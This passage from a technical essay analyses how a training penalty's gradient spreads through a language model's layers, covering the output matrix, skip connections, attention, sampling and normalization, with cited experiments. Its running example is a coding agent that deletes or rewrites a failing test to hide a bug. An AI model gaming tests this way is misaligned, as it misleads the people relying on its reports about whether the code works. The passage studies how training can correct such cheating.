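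These results apply to plain gradient descent, but language-model training commonly uses Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In their computations, they found no conserved quantity for two-layer linear networks or for an attention layer, except in a network with a single weight in each layer, where the difference between the two weights' absolute values stays fixed.

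They also studied networks made of blocks with skip connections. Inside a block, the conserved quantities are the same with or without the skip connection. But they proved that convolutional networks of this type have no conserved quantity linking neighboring layers in different blocks. So even under ideal gradient flow, the balance result does not fix the size of an early block's weights relative to a late block's, which is the comparison that matters when the goal is in an early block and the action is in a late one.

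## The final layer's share against the rest of the network

There is no general rule for how training balances the weights of different blocks, so we have to use the network's current weights and activations to calculate how a penalty is divided. The last layer is the easiest to separate from the rest. It only turns features into scores for actions, so the part of a penalty that changes its weights doesn't change how the network computes a goal or plan.

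### One matrix against everything below it

Let φ be the final features, the activations that the rest of the network passes to the last layer. The last layer computes the logits z = Wφ, where the output matrix W has one row of weights for each action. In a language model, the actions are the tokens in the vocabulary. Let d be the list of logit sensitivities, whose entries are 1 − π(a) for the sampled action a and −π(k) for every other action k.

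The gradient for W is the outer product dφᵀ, and its squared norm is ‖d‖² · ‖φ‖². All the weights below W affect the action only through φ, whose sensitivity is Wᵀd. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to those upstream weights, their gradient is JᵀWᵀd. The output matrix's share of the update is therefore

share of W = ‖d‖²‖φ‖² / (‖d‖²‖φ‖² + ‖JᵀWᵀd‖²).

The final layer's share grows with the size of the features it receives and shrinks as its weights, W, get larger. Depth also tends to reduce that share, because each additional layer adds a term to the upstream part that can't be negative.

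The choice of action matters as well. Multiplying out Wᵀd gives

Wᵀd = w_a − Σ_k π(k) · w_k,

which is the sampled action's row of W minus the average row, weighted by probability. Suppose a model splits its probability between the tokens "delete" and "remove", and their rows are nearly the same. The difference is then close to zero and the upstream weights receive almost nothing, while the gradient for W is as large as ever. If the model splits its probability between "delete" and "fix", whose rows probably differ more, more of the penalty goes upstream.

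Upstream gradients pass through W, which has long mattered in ordinary fine-tuning. A common way to adapt a trained network to a new task is to give it a random last layer and train all the weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that training through this random layer distorts features that were already good. On ten sets of images that differed from the training images, networks trained this way averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 66% when only the last layer was trained. Linear probing then fine-tuning, which trains the last layer first and then all the weights, beat both and changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

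Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, measured how the balance shifts. They compared the change in the logits that came through the upstream weights with the whole change, using RoBERTa-base, a language model, on a small classification dataset. With a random last layer the ratio was 0.20. After they had trained the last layer alone, it was 1.00. That first stage had raised the norm of W from 0.95 to 24.8, and the upstream part grows with the square of W's size. With a random last layer and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small added matrices in place of the full ones, the ratio was only 0.0004. (These are ratios of lengths, so they can exceed 1 and are not quite shares as defined here.)

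The upstream share can be large even when the features move little. With d and J held fixed, multiplying W by 10 makes the features move 10 times as far in one step and makes the upstream effect on the logits 100 times as large. With the larger W, the features need to move only a tenth as far to have the same effect on the action. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments, too, larger output weights almost always went with smaller changes in features.

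### How far each correction reaches

The two parts of the update also differ in which other situations they affect. One penalty changes W by −αp · dφᵀ. In another context, with final features φ′, that changes the logits by

Δz′ = −αp · (φ · φ′) · d.

The other context receives the same pattern of logit changes as the penalized one, scaled by the inner product of the two sets of features. How the network arrived at those features makes no difference. The upstream part is

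Δz′ = −αp · W J′ Jᵀ Wᵀ d,

where J′ is the matrix of derivatives in the other context. J′Jᵀ is large when changes to the same weights move the features in both contexts, so this part depends on how much internal computation the contexts share.

Adding the two matrices that multiply d gives the neural tangent kernel:

K = (φ · φ′) I + W J′ Jᵀ Wᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The kernel describes how a small gradient step on one input changes the logits on another. Tomihari, whose 2026 paper applies the split to reinforcement learning, calls the first term the Representation component and the second the Gradient component. Researchers call the kernel "empirical" when they compute it from the weights of an actual network instead of an idealized, infinitely wide one.

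In the small network for the coding agent, the two layers have nearly equal shares of the update, so updating either one lowers the probability of deleting the test by a similar amount. The table shows the effect of each change applied separately, with the learning rate times p equal to 0.1.

| Action | Before | Only the output matrix changes | Only the layer below changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the test | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.662 |
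| Rewrite the test | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.220 |
| Fix the bug | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.118 |

About three quarters of the lost probability goes to rewriting the test when only the output matrix changes, compared with half when only the lower layer changes. Changing the lower layer reduces the output of the shortcut unit, which supports both cheats, whereas changing the output matrix lowers the score for one cheat and raises it for the other.

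Now suppose the two inputs are 6 and −2 instead of 1 and 3. The shortcut unit still outputs 2, but for a different reason. The change to the output matrix lowers the logit for deleting by 0.12, exactly as much as in the penalized situation. The change to the lower layer has no effect at all, because the shifts in the unit's two incoming weights cancel on these inputs. (The repair unit is now on and the agent almost certainly fixes the bug, so the probabilities barely change either way.)

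A real agent may have very similar final features when it is about to delete a failing test to hide a bug and when it is about to delete an obsolete test at a user's request. To the extent that they are similar, the change to W makes both deletions less likely. The change to the upstream weights can affect the two deletions differently, but only if they depend on different weights.

Final features seem to be similar across very different prompts. Tomihari measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for features pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 500 prompts, the mean was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, both after supervised fine-tuning. If all the features have the same length, a penalty on one prompt changes another prompt's logits, through W alone, by about 60% as much as its own on average. The lowest similarity was 0.247 for Pythia and 0.042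 for Qwen. Tomihari took the features only at the end of each prompt, where the chat format always places the same marker, which may make them more alike than features in the middle of an answer.

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between different examples' gradients in a small text classifier rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. They attribute the rise to logic that the examples share in the last layer's inputs. But the first layer was a table of word embeddings, and two texts with few words in common use few of the same rows, so the low similarity there is weak evidence about how much reasoning the examples share.

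Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to the training data of larger models, used each layer's gradients to pick out harmful examples, removed the worst 30% and retrained. On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers gave the best results, beating the worst choice, usually the last layer, by 10 to 15%. This fits the idea that the last layer's gradients distinguish poorly between examples. But when Vitel and Chhabra combined scores by voting instead of averaging, one method using the last layer rose from twelfth place to first. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer did better than removing examples at random.

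### What the output matrix does to the sampled token

Tomihari proved that if the inner product of final features is never negative, the Representation component raises the sampled token's log-probability at least as much as any other token's, in every context. The sampled token has the largest entry of d because its entry is the only positive one. Multiplying the entries by a nonnegative φ · φ′ never reverses their order, and converting logit changes into log-probability changes subtracts the same number from all of them.

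Tomihari argues that with a positive reward, this makes the model more confident in what it already tends to produce. In the experiments, the entropy of the first token fell with every epoch of training and the answers became less diverse.

The proposition covers one sampled token at a time, so it doesn't by itself show that confidence rises on average. If every action earned the same reward, the average update would be zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average. Confidence rises on average only if better rewards tend to go to tokens that are already likely. Tomihari's data are compatible with this. After one epoch of training, first-token entropy was 1.52 for the group trained on high-reward data and 2.44 for the group trained on low-reward data.

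Tomihari discusses only positive rewards, so this account of penalties is inferred from the same algebra. A negative advantage reverses the order, so the sampled token's log-probability falls at least as much as any other token's in every context, including contexts where that token was the right choice. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities in the penalized context, even in contexts where those tokens make no sense. Confidence in these other contexts can also rise or fall, depending on how likely the sampled token already is there.

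Experiments that train only on wrong answers support the part about confidence. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with penalties alone, and its entropy on new problems stayed close to the original model's. Training only on correct answers made entropy drop quickly. Their objective uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which gives unlikely tokens a weaker signal. *EAPO* (2026) reports that on open-ended questions negative samples raise entropy and positive ones lower it, and *EntroPIC* (2025) proves the same for rewards with two values and an average advantage of zero.

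In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that entropy rose when they increased the penalty on the most likely tokens in wrong answers and fell when they increased it on the least likely tokens, as in the three-action example. They also found that Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on penalties alone, drifted toward irrelevant tokens and eventually produced garbled text. One would expect this if penalties keep raising the probability of tokens in contexts where they don't belong. But all of these experiments trained the whole network, so they can't show how much of the effect came through W.

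### Training the output matrix first

Tomihari also tracked how quickly different parts of Pythia-2.8B changed during reinforcement learning. He plotted each part's distance from its starting weights as a fraction of its distance at the end of training, covering each of the 32 transformer layers, the token embeddings, the final normalization and the output matrix. The output matrix approached its final distance earliest, both with GRPO and with a method that compares each answer with the average of the others.

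This finding concerns when the layers moved, not how far, because every curve is scaled to end at 1. If the output matrix moves 0.01 in total and covers 90% of that in the first epoch, while an early layer moves 1 and covers 30%, the output matrix is ahead on the plot although the early layer has moved 33 times as far. Distance doesn't measure a layer's share of the update either, since a small movement of sensitive weights can change the action more than a large movement of others. Finding the size of each part's change requires layer-by-layer measurements without this rescaling.

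Tomihari took the early movement as a reason to train the output matrix W first. This method, classifier-first reinforcement learning, trains only W for one epoch and then trains all the weights as usual. Tomihari tested it on Pythia-2.8B with GRPO and rewards from a separate scoring model, averaging over three runs. The first stage hardly improved the reward, but the next epoch brought the largest gain, and the reward rose faster than in training without the first stage.

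Classifier-first training resembles linear probing then fine-tuning, but Tomihari found that it works differently. Linear probing greatly increases the size of the output weights and reduces later changes to the features. In classifier-first training, the average norm of W's rows went from 0.9892 to 0.9893, and the features changed about as much as they did without the first stage. The rows that changed most in ordinary GRPO were those for words such as "bringing" and "Several", while the first stage mainly changed rows for the end-of-text marker, line breaks and words such as "Supplementary". Tomihari suggests that these changes alter the Gradient component in a way that helps the upstream weights learn, but didn't measure that component before and after the first stage.

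The weak first stage is better evidence than the early movement of how much the final layer contributes relative to the rest of the network. At the learning rate Tomihari used, training W alone for an epoch did little for the reward, so most of the improvement needed changes to the layers below W. But the experiment trained all those layers together, so it doesn't separate the contribution of the layer just below W, which also helps select the action, from that of the earliest layers.

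## How skip connections and attention carry the penalty back

Tomihari's experiment treated everything below the output matrix as one unit. A language model has dozens of layers there, and they don't form a simple chain. Skip connections let a signal pass around a layer, and attention lets it pass from one token to another. Gradients also take these routes in the backward pass.

### Around each block or through it

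In a chain, each layer's output replaces its input. A block with a skip connection adds its output to its input instead:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)).

Here x(ℓ) is the list of activations that enters block ℓ, and f_ℓ is what the block computes. In a transformer, this running sum is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once with an attention block, which reads from earlier tokens, and once with a feed-forward block, which works on one token's activations at a time.

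Write δ(ℓ) for the sensitivities of log π(a) to x(ℓ). A small change in x(ℓ) reaches x(ℓ+1) both as an unchanged copy and through f_ℓ, so the chain rule gives

δ(ℓ) = δ(ℓ+1) + F_ℓᵀ δ(ℓ+1),

where F_ℓ is the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input. The sensitivity below a block is the sensitivity above it plus the part that returns through the block.

Let δ_out be the sensitivity to the stream after the last block. If the output matrix W read the stream directly, δ_out would be the vector Wᵀd from the previous section. (Transformers normalize the stream first.) With two blocks, applying the rule twice gives

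δ(1) = δ_out + F_2ᵀδ_out + F_1ᵀδ_out + F_1ᵀF_2ᵀδ_out.

Each term corresponds to one path from the output back to the input, which goes around both blocks, through one of them, or through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2^n paths.

The gradient for the weights of block ℓ depends on δ(ℓ+1), the sensitivity to the sum that the block writes into. That sensitivity is δ_out, which the skip connections carry back unchanged past all the later blocks, plus the terms that return through those blocks. The first of 64 blocks therefore receives the same direct signal, δ_out, as the last. Depth alone doesn't weaken the penalty, although the returning terms can strengthen the direct signal or cancel some of it.

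### The three-weight chain with a skip

We can add a skip connection around the plan weight in the earlier chain:

goal = w1 · x,  sum = goal + w2 · goal,  logit = w3 · sum.

With x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5 as before, the goal is 2 and the plan weight adds w2 · goal = 1, for a sum of 3. Setting w3 = 1/3 keeps the logit at 1 and the action's probability at 73.1%. The derivatives of the logit are (1 + w2) · w3 = 0.5 for the goal weight w1, w3 · goal = 0.67 for the plan weight w2, and 3 for the last weight w3. Their shares of the total squared derivative are 2.6%, 4.6% and 92.8%.

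Without the skip, the plan weight had 76.2% and the last weight 19.0%. The last weight now gets almost everything because its input is a larger sum and the weight is smaller. The goal weight's derivative of 0.5 is the sum of 1/3 through the skip and 1/6 through the plan weight, so two thirds of its gradient bypasses the plan.

These figures follow from the chosen weights. Other values that also give a logit of 1 divide the penalty differently:

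| Goal weight | Plan weight | Last weight | Share of goal weight | Share of plan weight | Share of last weight | Part of the goal's gradient that arrives by the skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2.6% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 62.9% | 1.7% | 35.4% | 1/3 |

The plan weight gets little in all three rows. In the chain without a skip, each weight times its gradient came to the same number. With the skip, that product is still 0.269 for the goal weight and the last weight, but for the plan weight it is only the part of 0.269 that passes through the plan, which is a third in the first row. A block that adds a small part of the stream therefore has a small total of weight times gradient, but its gradient can still be large if its weights are small.

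Paths can also cancel when the plan weight is negative. With weights of 2, −0.5 and 1, the skip alone would give the goal weight a derivative of 1, but the path through the plan weight contributes −0.5, leaving 0.5. The shares are then 4.8%, 76.2% and 19.0%, the same as in the first chain, which has no skip.

None of these rows predicts how the penalty is divided in a language model. The sum tends to grow as more blocks add to it, which increases the last weight's share of the penalty, but normalization rescales the sum before it reaches the output matrix.

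### Path lengths in image networks

The practice of counting paths comes from research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used it to explain why a trained residual network still works after losing a block. They took a 110-layer network with 54 blocks and deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Almost none of the deletions noticeably changed the network's performance on CIFAR-10 images. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, and deleting those had only a modest effect. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, performance fell to the level of guessing. Deleting a block from the residual network removes only half of its paths, but VGG has a single path that runs through every layer, so deleting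 any layer breaks it.

They then measured how much gradient paths of each length carry. During the backward pass they chose k blocks at random and sent the gradient through those blocks and around the others, taking 1,000 measurements for each k. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied the average gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths.

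A simple calculation gives nearly the same range. If every block returns a quarter as much signal as its skip connection, a path through k blocks carries (1/4)^k of the signal, and there are "54 choose k" such paths. About 97% of the total then comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, because there are few shorter paths and each longer path carries very little signal.

Veit and colleagues also retrained the network on 23 randomly chosen blocks per batch, which kept the paths short. The retrained network's error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than the sum over paths, which multiplies the number of paths by their average gradient size. That calculation can overstate the combined gradient because gradients are vectors that can partly cancel.

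The experiment measured the gradient that reaches the bottom of the network, most of which travels along short paths, so it doesn't show that the last layers change most. A path through 11 of 54 blocks is also far from direct. In the simple calculation, the path that skips every block carries less than 0.001% of the total.

### Do short paths favor direct effects over plans?

A computation can raise an action's probability by writing straight to the logits, or by writing a plan into the stream that later blocks turn into an action. The direct signal δ_out covers only the first route, because it measures how each number in the stream affects the action through the output matrix alone.

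Take an early planning unit with an output of 1. It writes an amount a to a "plan" number in the stream and an amount b to a "score" number that serves as the action's logit. A later block multiplies the plan by c and adds it to the score, so

logit = b + c · a.

At first b is 0, so the unit affects the action only through the plan. The derivatives are c for the plan-writing weight a, 1 for the direct weight b, and a for the later block's weight c. Dividing the penalty among these three weights gives:

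| a | c | Share that weakens the plan | Share that makes the planning unit oppose the action directly | Share that weakens the later block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |

In the first row, the early unit's weights receive two thirds of the update, but half of that share goes to the direct weight b. The change to b makes the unit lower this action's score whenever the plan is active, without weakening the plan. A coding agent trained this way could delete fewer tests and still have the same plan. So a large change in early layers doesn't prove that the penalty weakened the plan they represent.

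Recent experiments on language models bear on which route real plans take. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model must settle on the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The model with 14 billion parameters gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always gave "a". Using transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a feed-forward block's computation into separate features, they found features for the planned noun active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made it more likely.

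They then repeated both interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features hurt as often as it helped. The plan for "accountant" therefore acts largely through later features that promote "a" or "an".

If the model produced "an" and a trainer penalized it, the derivatives would follow the same routes in reverse. Most of the correction to the planning features would have to come through the later blocks, with little arriving directly. This is an inference, because Hanna and Ameisen made large changes to activations and didn't compute gradients. They also studied grammatical agreement one word ahead, which is a modest kind of plan.

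Hanna and Ameisen found that only a small share of the total influence on the output flowed through the planning features. They suggest that much of the rest came from features that raise "a" and "an" alike. If "a" were the main alternative, those features would receive little of a penalty on "an", because the penalty would push the two logits in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts and the effects would mostly cancel. The planning features' share of the penalty could therefore be larger than their share of the total influence.

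### What attention sends to earlier tokens

So far the plan and the action have belonged to the same token. A plan can also form at an earlier token, and the later token can use it only through attention.

An attention head gives every token j that it can read a score s_j and a value v_j, a list of numbers computed from that token's residual stream. The score comes from comparing a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at token j. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights a_j, and the head outputs

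o = Σ_j a_j · v_j.

Let δ_o be the sensitivity of the action's log-probability to o. Raising v_j slightly raises o by a_j times as much, so

∂ log π(a)/∂v_j = a_j · δ_o.

For the scores, we can reuse the softmax derivative from the logits. Raising s_j slightly raises a_j at the rate a_j(1 − a_j) and lowers every other weight a_m at the rate a_j · a_m. Adding up the effects on the output gives ∂o/∂s_j = a_j(v_j − o), and therefore

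∂ log π(a)/∂s_j = a_j (v_j − o) · δ_o.

The difference v_j − o equals (1 − a_j) times the gap between v_j and the weighted average of the other values. The derivative with respect to the score therefore contains the factor a_j(1 − a_j), the same product that made the average signal vanish for very likely and very unlikely actions.

| Attention weight on the earlier token | Factor on the value's derivative | Factor on the score's derivative |
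|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

When an attention head puts almost all its weight on one token, the penalty reaches that token's value vector at nearly full strength but hardly changes the attention scores that produced the weighting. A token that gets almost no weight from the head receives almost none of the penalty through either its value vector or its attention score.

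From the value and the key, the correction continues down the earlier token's residual stream, through all the blocks below the head, by the same rule as before. Attention heads in those blocks can then carry it to still earlier tokens, including those in the prompt. The trainer never assigns an advantage to the words of a user's request, but the computations the network ran on those words still change if the penalized action depended on them.

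### Where sampling cuts the path

No derivative passes through a sampled token, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the token the same or replaces it with another.

Suppose the coding agent forms a plan while reading the request, writes "I'll clean up the test files first", and then deletes the failing test. The plan made the deletion more likely partly through attention, because the computation behind the deletion uses activations from the request. The plan also led the agent to write the sentence, which made deletion a natural next step. A penalty on the deletion alone corrects the plan for its effect through attention, but not for its effect through the sentence.

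The trainer can correct the sentence's wording by giving its tokens a negative advantage too. Methods that assign one advantage to a whole answer do this automatically. Each token of the sentence then has its own gradient, which also reaches the plan through attention. If only the deletion gets the negative advantage, no gradient directly discourages the choice of sentence, although the weights that produced it may change.

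### Do networks prepare for later tokens?

Ordinary pretraining has the same structure. The network learns to predict each next token, and errors at later tokens send gradients back to the activations at earlier ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines what the network learns from those gradients, and distinguishes two explanations for why activations at one token help with later ones. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something at the earlier token that is useless there but will be useful at a later one. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later.

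They tested this with myopic training, which blocks the gradient from the loss at one token to the hidden states of earlier tokens. The network can still read those states, and the weights that turn them into keys and values still learn, but no gradient trains the network to store information in them for later use.

In one version of an artificial task built to reward preparation, the normalized loss was 0.0030 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero would score 1.26. The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, although it had never learned to prepare for later ones.

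How much a model needs to prepare for later tokens depends on the task and apparently on the model's size. When multiplying a seven-digit number by a four-digit one, the ordinary model was right 96% of the time and the myopic one 60%. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss on ordinary text between the two kinds of model grew with size. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a network's internal computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens on a grammar task, but about tokens much further ahead on a path-finding task.

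In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories, 3.29 with myopic training against 2.53 without it. Wu and colleagues used different data and models, so the two gaps are hard to compare, but model size can't be the only factor. Parts of speech and other simple syntax did not need pre-caching. In Gemma 2, a larger language model, the features that mattered most for later predictions relative to the next one were not the ones that best revealed upcoming tokens, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

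A penalty on a later token reaches computations at earlier tokens by the same backward route that myopic training blocks. The penalty can weaken a plan that exists only because later tokens needed it without affecting the prediction at the earlier token. If the plan consists of breadcrumbs, features that the earlier prediction also uses, weakening it disturbs that prediction too.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of gradient directly in checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The gradient from each token's own prediction was consistently larger than the one sent back from later tokens. If the same were true in reinforcement learning, most of a correction would go to the computation at the penalized token. But these gradients came from predicting ordinary text, with a loss at every position, and a penalty applied only to the final action could divide differently.

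Rofin and colleagues distinguish another route, which they call circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every token, so a gradient from one token also changes the computation at all the others. A penalty can therefore alter the computation that forms a plan even if no derivative reaches the activations that held the plan. Whether the penalty weakens or strengthens the plan depends on what those weights did at the penalized token.

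### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

Rhyming couplets can test whether a language model holds a plan at an earlier token. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reviews the best-known result, published by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the newline. Across 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

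If a trainer penalized "rabbit", attention would carry the correction back to the newline features that held the plan. The plan also affected the words in between, which the model chose to lead up to "rabbit". The penalty on "rabbit" can't correct those choices, because the model sampled the words.

Open models mostly don't show the same plan. In four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin replaced the activations at the newline in every layer with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Because his models were far smaller than Anthropic's, he treats this as a limit on where the finding applies, not a refutation. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, steered open models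 toward a chosen rhyme by changing activations before the line began, and the wording leading up to the rhyme often changed too.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the token that holds a model's plan for the rhyme in a couplet. They replaced the activations at a single token and layer with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the completed line switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked in early layers but stopped working around layer 30. There, replacing the activations at the newline began to work instead, and at the best layer it switched the rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model they tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the newline's activations had almost no effect, although in the largest models a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme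 from them.

In Gemma, a penalty on the rhyme can therefore reach the plan at the newline. In the other models, changing the newline's activations hardly affects the rhyme, so the rhyme's sensitivity to them is probably small, and most of the correction should go to the last word of the first line. Information that a classifier can read from an activation receives no correction unless the action depends on it.

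Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma to five attention heads that attend from the newline to the last word. Three of them put weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 on that word. A penalty passing back through these three heads reaches the content they copy at nearly full strength, but on the way to their attention scores it is multiplied by a factor of at most 0.05. Replacing the outputs of these three heads alone had almost no effect on the rhyme, while replacing all five switched it 46% of the time. The other two heads had attention weights between 0.35 and 0.55, where the factor on the scores is close to its maximum of 0.25. A penalty could therefore change where those two heads attend far more easily than where the other three do.

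## How normalization changes the division

The formulas for skip connections and attention left out normalization, which language models use to rescale the residual stream to a standard length at certain points. This helps keep training stable. Normalization also changes the size and direction of the gradient as the penalty passes back through it. The effect on early and late layers depends on where the designers put the normalization.

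### Two effects on the gradient

There are two common kinds of normalization. RMSNorm divides a list of activations x, with D entries, by the square root of their mean square:

N(x) = √D · x / ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result always has length √D. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then does the same. Both usually multiply each entry by a learned number, the gain γ, which we can take to be 1 for now.

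To find the derivative, move x by a small step v. If v points along x, then x only gets longer or shorter, and N(x) stays the same. If v is perpendicular to x, then x turns through an angle of ‖v‖/‖x‖. N(x) turns through the same angle, and because its length is √D, it moves by √D/‖x‖ times v. The matrix of derivatives is therefore

J = (√D/‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

where the bracket removes the part of a step that points along x. J is symmetric, so the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the same matrix. The gradient shrinks as x grows, and its part along x vanishes. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, derived the matrix for LayerNorm, which also removes the part that would shift every entry equally.

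For example, let x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and suppose the sensitivity of the action's log-probability to the normalized list is (1, 0). Subtracting the part of this sensitivity along x, (0.36, 0.48), leaves (0.64, −0.48). Multiplying by √2/5 gives a sensitivity to x of (0.181, −0.136). If x were (6, 8), the normalized list would be the same, but the sensitivity to x would be half as large, (0.091, −0.068).

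Only the first entry of the normalized list affects the action here. The second activation still has a sensitivity of −0.136, because raising it makes x longer, and the rescaling then reduces the first entry. If one block wrote the 3 and another wrote the 4, a penalty would weaken what the first block writes and strengthen what the second writes, although the second block affects the action only through the rescaling.

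Multiplying each activation by its sensitivity and adding the results gives 3 × 0.181 − 4 × 0.136, which is zero apart from rounding. The sum is always zero for a list that the network normalizes, because the gradient is perpendicular to the list. In ReLU networks without normalization, the weights times their gradients added up to the same total T in every layer, so layers with small weights had to have large gradients. In layers below a normalization, the corresponding total is zero, so small weights don't force the gradients to be large.

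### Pre-LN and Post-LN, step by step

The original transformer normalized the stream after each block had added its output:

x(ℓ+1) = N(x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))).

This is Post-LN. Most large language models now use Pre-LN, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that a block reads:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(N(x(ℓ))),

with one more normalization between the last block and the output matrix.

In Post-LN, the backward signal cannot bypass the normalizations. It goes from the logits through the last block's normalization, splits between that block and its skip connection, then goes through the normalization of the block below, and so on. In a 12-block model, the signal has passed through all 12 blocks' normalizations when it reaches the first block.

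In Pre-LN, the final normalization multiplies the signal once by √D/‖x‖, where x is the finished stream. The skip connections then carry the signal unchanged down to every block. Only the part that returns through a block passes through another normalization, the one on that block's input.

The stream's size at a Pre-LN block's own depth does not directly affect the gradients of that block's weights. For example, the gradient of the matrix with which a feed-forward block writes to the stream is the outer product of δ(ℓ+1), the sensitivity to the stream above the block, and the block's hidden activations. The block computes those activations from a normalized input, so they don't grow with the stream. Depth therefore affects this gradient mainly through δ(ℓ+1).

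In a pre-LN network, rescaling the weights can also change how a penalty is divided without changing the network's behavior. Doubling the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream doubles the stream at every depth. Every block still reads the same normalized input, and the action probabilities stay the same. But the gradients of the doubled weights halve, while the output matrix's gradient is unchanged. If the output matrix and the doubled weights had equal gradients before, the output matrix's share of their combined update rises from 50% to 80%.

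### Gradients at the start of training

Xiong and colleagues analyzed both designs at initialization, when the weights are random. In Post-LN, the sum entering each feed-forward normalization has a squared length of about 1.5D, so the normalization multiplies the gradient by √(2/3), or 0.82. These factors multiply across layers, giving a term of (2/3)^((L−l)/2) for layer l of L. This term is 0.36 for the first of six layers and 0.11 for the first of twelve.

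This term alone doesn't prove that early layers receive less, because the signal returning through each block makes the gradient larger again. With random weights, a feed-forward block multiplies the squared lengths of both the stream going forward and the gradient going backward by 1.5. The normalization multiplies the gradient's squared length by 2/3, which cancels the block's increase. Attention blocks can still produce a decline because they add an average over tokens. If the activations at different tokens are more alike than the gradients are, attention lengthens the stream more than it lengthens the gradient.

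Xiong and colleagues measured feed-forward gradients in a translation model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. In Post-LN the gradients were larger in layers closer to the output, and in Pre-LN they were almost the same in every layer. When the researchers varied the encoder and decoder from 6 to 14 layers each, the gradient of the last feed-forward layer stayed near 1.6 in Post-LN. In Pre-LN it fell as the model got deeper, as their theory predicted, because the residual stream reaching the final normalization has a larger norm in a deeper model.

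The bound on the squared gradient of the last Pre-LN layer shrinks in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. If every layer's gradient shrank this way, the blocks' total squared gradient would stay roughly constant as L grew, so adding blocks would no longer reduce the output matrix's share.

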